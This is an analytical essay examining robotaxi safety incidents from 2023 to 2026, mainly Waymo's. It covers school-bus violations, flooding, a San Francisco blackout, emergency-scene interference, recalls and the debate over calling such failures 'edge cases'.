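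But in Waymo's comparison, the human driver also starts at 17 miles an hour. A car doing 15 would have stopped in the same distance with the same braking. The limit at the spot was 25, but a 15-mile-an-hour school zone had ended only 40 feet earlier. A careful parent who saw the queue, the children and the crossing guard might have been driving at 12. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at that hour. Perception and emergency braking seem to have worked well, so if anything failed, it was the choice of speed.

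Both agencies are still investigating, and Waymo's account describes no change to its software. Queues outside schools are common everywhere, so the cause wasn't local. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, which suggests it had enough information to predict that children would be there.

The Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler found a less dangerous but more frequent problem at a marked crosswalk on Fowler's street in San Francisco. As Ionescu summarises the test, Fowler stepped onto the crosswalk, looked at each approaching Waymo and waited to see if it would stop. More than a dozen drove past without stopping in one week. Waymo replied that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

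Under this explanation, the behaviour is a design choice rather than a fault, and it resembles the reasoning that let Cruise's car accelerate towards a woman in its lane. A forecast that someone will wait may be right almost every time, because most people do wait when they see that a car isn't slowing. The car's own behaviour therefore helps make the forecast correct. Fowler's account can't show how often this happens, since Ionescu's summary doesn't give the number of Waymos that stopped. It also comes from one crosswalk in 2024, and the software has changed since then.

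### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside such a bus. It then drove round the front and down the other side, passing close to children who were getting off (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

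Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its planning software has a rule against holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The rule had worked until a new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, improved how the cars predicted other vehicles' intentions. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then inferred that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

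The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on a five-lane road, the first vehicle to do so. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

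On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The fix may still have helped. The faulty release was on the road for about two months. If NHTSA counted incidents for four months after the fix, an unchanged rate would put two-thirds of them in the later period, and a bare majority there would mean that the rate had roughly halved. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)).

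Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, but Waymo had driven about 2.5 times as far in Austin by June 2026, so the two rates per mile are close. Detection also affects the counts. The Austin bus had stop-arm cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and a district without them would find fewer violations on identical streets. The count of 19 also seems to be out of date. Austin's district had cited it in a letter asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025) mentioned that letter to Waymo in November 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, and at least three more incidents followed by the end of the following March.

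The fault was in software used in every city, though it could only appear in places with American-style school buses. Because of this shared software, a robotaxi fleet can gain or lose the ability to follow a local rule in every city at once.

### Dim lights, hidden officers and deep water

In May 2026 a video showed a Waymo running a red light at Irving Boulevard and Inwood Road in Dallas. The company blamed a "heavily dimmed" signal, which the car had viewed from the right-turn lane, and said it was addressing the problem (The Dallas Express' *Waymo Suspends Dallas, Austin, Houston Robotaxis After Flood Incidents*). If that is correct, the car's perception failed for a local cause, one faulty light seen from one angle. But every city has some worn-out signals, and an operator can't know in advance which ones its cars will misread. A cautious planner would stop the car at any light it couldn't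 read.

Robotaxis have more trouble following police officers who direct traffic by hand. Austin police reported in 2026 that Waymo's cars had failed to obey officers' hand signals. In November, Waymo recalled its software after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, then failed to stay stopped (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). The software apparently treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight. The error resembles Cruise's in one respect, because in both cases a person still mattered just as much after the sensors had lost them.

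The risk from flooding depends much more on the city. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down, but drove in and ended up in a creek. The car's perception system had detected the water, but its planner had no rule that made it stop, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*. Waymo then restricted service when flooding was likely. A month later another car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, before the National Weather Service had issued an alert that would have kept it away. Waymo then paused service in five cities. The missing rule could have gone unnoticed for years in Phoenix or Los Angeles, where heavy rain is rarer.

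These incidents led to most of Waymo's recent recalls.

| Recall | Cars | What some cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software; NHTSA is reviewing whether it worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed, then drove into floodwater | Limits on service in bad weather; no final fix when Waymo filed |
| June 2026 | Thousands | Entered freeway construction zones | Waymo paused freeway rides, then resumed them in the summer |
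| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Used closed freeway lanes; didn't stay stopped for officers | Freeway fix in development; new software for hand signals installed by 6 November |

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes the June recall, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the November total, the whole fleet. Waymo issued five recalls in a year, up from three in the previous 22 months. This rise is poor evidence that the software is getting worse, since a larger fleet exposes more faults and a company that recalls promptly will have more recalls. Repeated recalls for similar behaviour are more worrying. The summer's freeway fix evidently didn't cover all the closures the cars met in the autumn.

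### A power cut and a fireworks night

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Nearly 1,600 Waymo cars froze for at least two minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the company's fleet in the city at about 1,000, so either the 1,600 includes cars that froze more than once or the fleet was larger.

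Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California's rules require of human drivers. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go. The company said that its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025)). That figure presumably counts every pass through a junction, and it equals about four successes for each car that froze.

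Requests for help that cause no trouble on an ordinary day can stop traffic when hundreds of cars send them at once. Suppose 40 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer. If 20 cars ask at once, all get answers within 30 seconds. If 400 ask, the last cars wait five minutes in the middle of a junction, and the cars behind them get stuck and may need help themselves. Mobile phone networks also failed during the power cut, so some cars may have had no connection. Waymo said the scale of the disruption had overwhelmed parts of its system (eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025)) and promised software that would cope better.

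Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Power cuts happen in every city, and experts told Smart Cities Dive that the failure was foreseeable. The disruption was worse in San Francisco because it had so many Waymos, and the same fault would have been only a nuisance in a city with 50 robotaxis.

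In a similar failure in March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web, though a power cut didn't cause that one. In both cities, the cars shared a weakness that affected them at the same moment, a risk that a city full of separate human drivers doesn't have.

San Francisco's next large failure came on the Fourth of July in 2026, when more than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for the fireworks and Waymos blocked junctions as people moved around them. Some drivers sat behind the cars for more than three hours. Several cars ran out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic the cars had helped to cause. At least two Waymos drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. A passenger in the other told the New York Times, in the article carried by The Star, that a man had run into the road and lit a firework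 in front of the car, which then drove over it.

Waymo had prepared for the evening by placing an employee in the city's emergency centre, agreeing to limit pick-up places, and having a team that could take manual control of stuck cars. Reports of stalled cars still arrived more than two hours before the show started. The planner's role looks like the freezing robot problem on a large scale. But the stopped cars blocked the neighbourhood because of the fleet's size, its batteries and the towing plan, so better forecasts of pedestrians would have solved only part of the problem.

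### Ambulances and emergency scenes

On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people and injured 15 on Sixth Street in Austin, and a video from around that time showed a Waymo blocking an ambulance near the scene (Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*). The video can't show whether the software failed to recognise the ambulance or recognised it but found no path out of the way.

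A Cruise car caused concern in similar circumstances in June 2023, when it stopped a block from a mass shooting in San Francisco's Mission District and emergency crews had to go round it (Streetsblog California (2023)). Two companies' cars had the same trouble in two cities, so Austin's streets are unlikely to be the cause. Emergency scenes combine several things that are hard for the software to handle, including officers' gestures, vehicles parked at odd angles and people who move unpredictably.

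Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and paramedics. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones, but gives no numbers, dates or cities. In *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), Axios interpreted the letter as aimed at Waymo and noted that the agency had not opened a formal investigation, though it often does so for comparable problems. NHTSA called the companies to meetings and has started work on federal safety standards for driverless cars.

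San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California to set standards for how robotaxis behave during major events and emergencies. He also backed a federal bill that would require operators to staff a hotline for emergency crews. A hotline would help with a car that is already stuck, but only if someone answers within seconds, even during a disaster, when most crews would be calling.

### Austin's log and what it misses

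Austin lists incidents involving self-driving cars on an online dashboard. By mid-May 2026 the dashboard showed 31 for the year, including two in which cars failed to stop for school buses. A log like this can include incidents that crash data leave out, such as a car blocking a lane or ignoring a police officer without hitting anyone. It also gives dates and a rough idea of which problems recur.

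The log's totals are less useful. The school district and the NTSB identified at least three school-bus incidents, on 12 and 14 January and 25 March (Audacy reported the last). In mid-May the log listed only two, so it misses some incidents even where there are cameras. It also can't include incidents that nobody reports. The total combines every company in the city and doesn't adjust for mileage, so it could rise as fleets grow even if each car drove better.

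Dallas has no such log, so the two cities' public records show 31 incidents in Austin and none in Dallas. That difference reflects record-keeping and is not evidence about the streets. In federal crash reports, however, Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber, had 16 crashes in the two cities between December and early May, most of them in Dallas, where its Uber service had started in December. All 16 happened with a safety driver in the car.

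Even a well-reported crash can be wrongly blamed on self-driving software. On 27 June 2026, a Waymo hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road in London while trying to turn right across oncoming traffic. People who saw a photograph of the crash online took it as proof that driverless cars couldn't handle London. Waymo told James O'Malley (2026), who writes the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, that a specialist had been driving manually. O'Malley understands that the software had driven the car until it stopped in a queue, when the specialist took over and pulled out.

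O'Malley calls the crash another example of the danger of human drivers, but it is only one crash. It would be more useful to know why the specialist took over. If the software was stuck waiting for a gap, the incident would be weak evidence that London's traffic makes robotaxis slow, even though a person caused the collision.

### The argument over edge cases

Companies often describe incidents like these as edge cases, which suggests they are rare and nobody could have planned for them. In the letter, Morrison rejects the term for emergency scenes. Raifman, the Berkeley researcher, objects more broadly that an edge case for a robotaxi may be routine for a city.

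Raifman's point is hard to dispute for most of the incidents here, since a city's own staff plan for power cuts, floods, school buses and Fourth of July fireworks. The label fits Cruise's crash better, because very few pedestrians land in front of a second car after a first has hit them. But Koopman notes that Cruise staff had used the phrase "insane hypothetical", and argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable shouldn't replace methodical safety engineering.

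Waymo replies that edge cases are becoming less frequent as it expands, and that each one leads to improvements. It aims to build software that can handle situations it hasn't seen before. But even if the number of incidents per mile, which a company would use to judge its software, is falling, residents and fire chiefs can still face more incidents in total. Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 by the summer of 2026. If edge cases per mile had halved and each car drove as far as before, the total would still have almost tripled.

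The rate also depends on how Waymo counts edge cases. It could count the December power cut as one edge case or as 1,600. Counting it as one would barely affect the rate per million miles, though it was probably the most disruptive day that robotaxis had caused in any American city until then.

Koopman argues that the cars often fail to detect when they are in trouble, and that Waymo has responded by relying on remote staff instead of fixing this underlying weakness. The incidents support this only in part. Cruise's car dragged a woman without waiting for advice, and the Waymo in San Antonio drove into water that it had detected. But in the power cut many cars did detect that they were unsure, and the system for answering them couldn't keep up. In Austin, the car that stopped for the school bus sent the right query, but remote staff answered it incorrectly.

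Those two kinds of failure need different remedies. A car that doesn't detect when it can't handle a situation needs better software, while one that detects the problem but waits too long for help needs more support staff, better connections or permission to proceed without approval. Operators could measure how common each failure is by reviewing recordings of every incident in a city and counting how often the car requested help beforehand.
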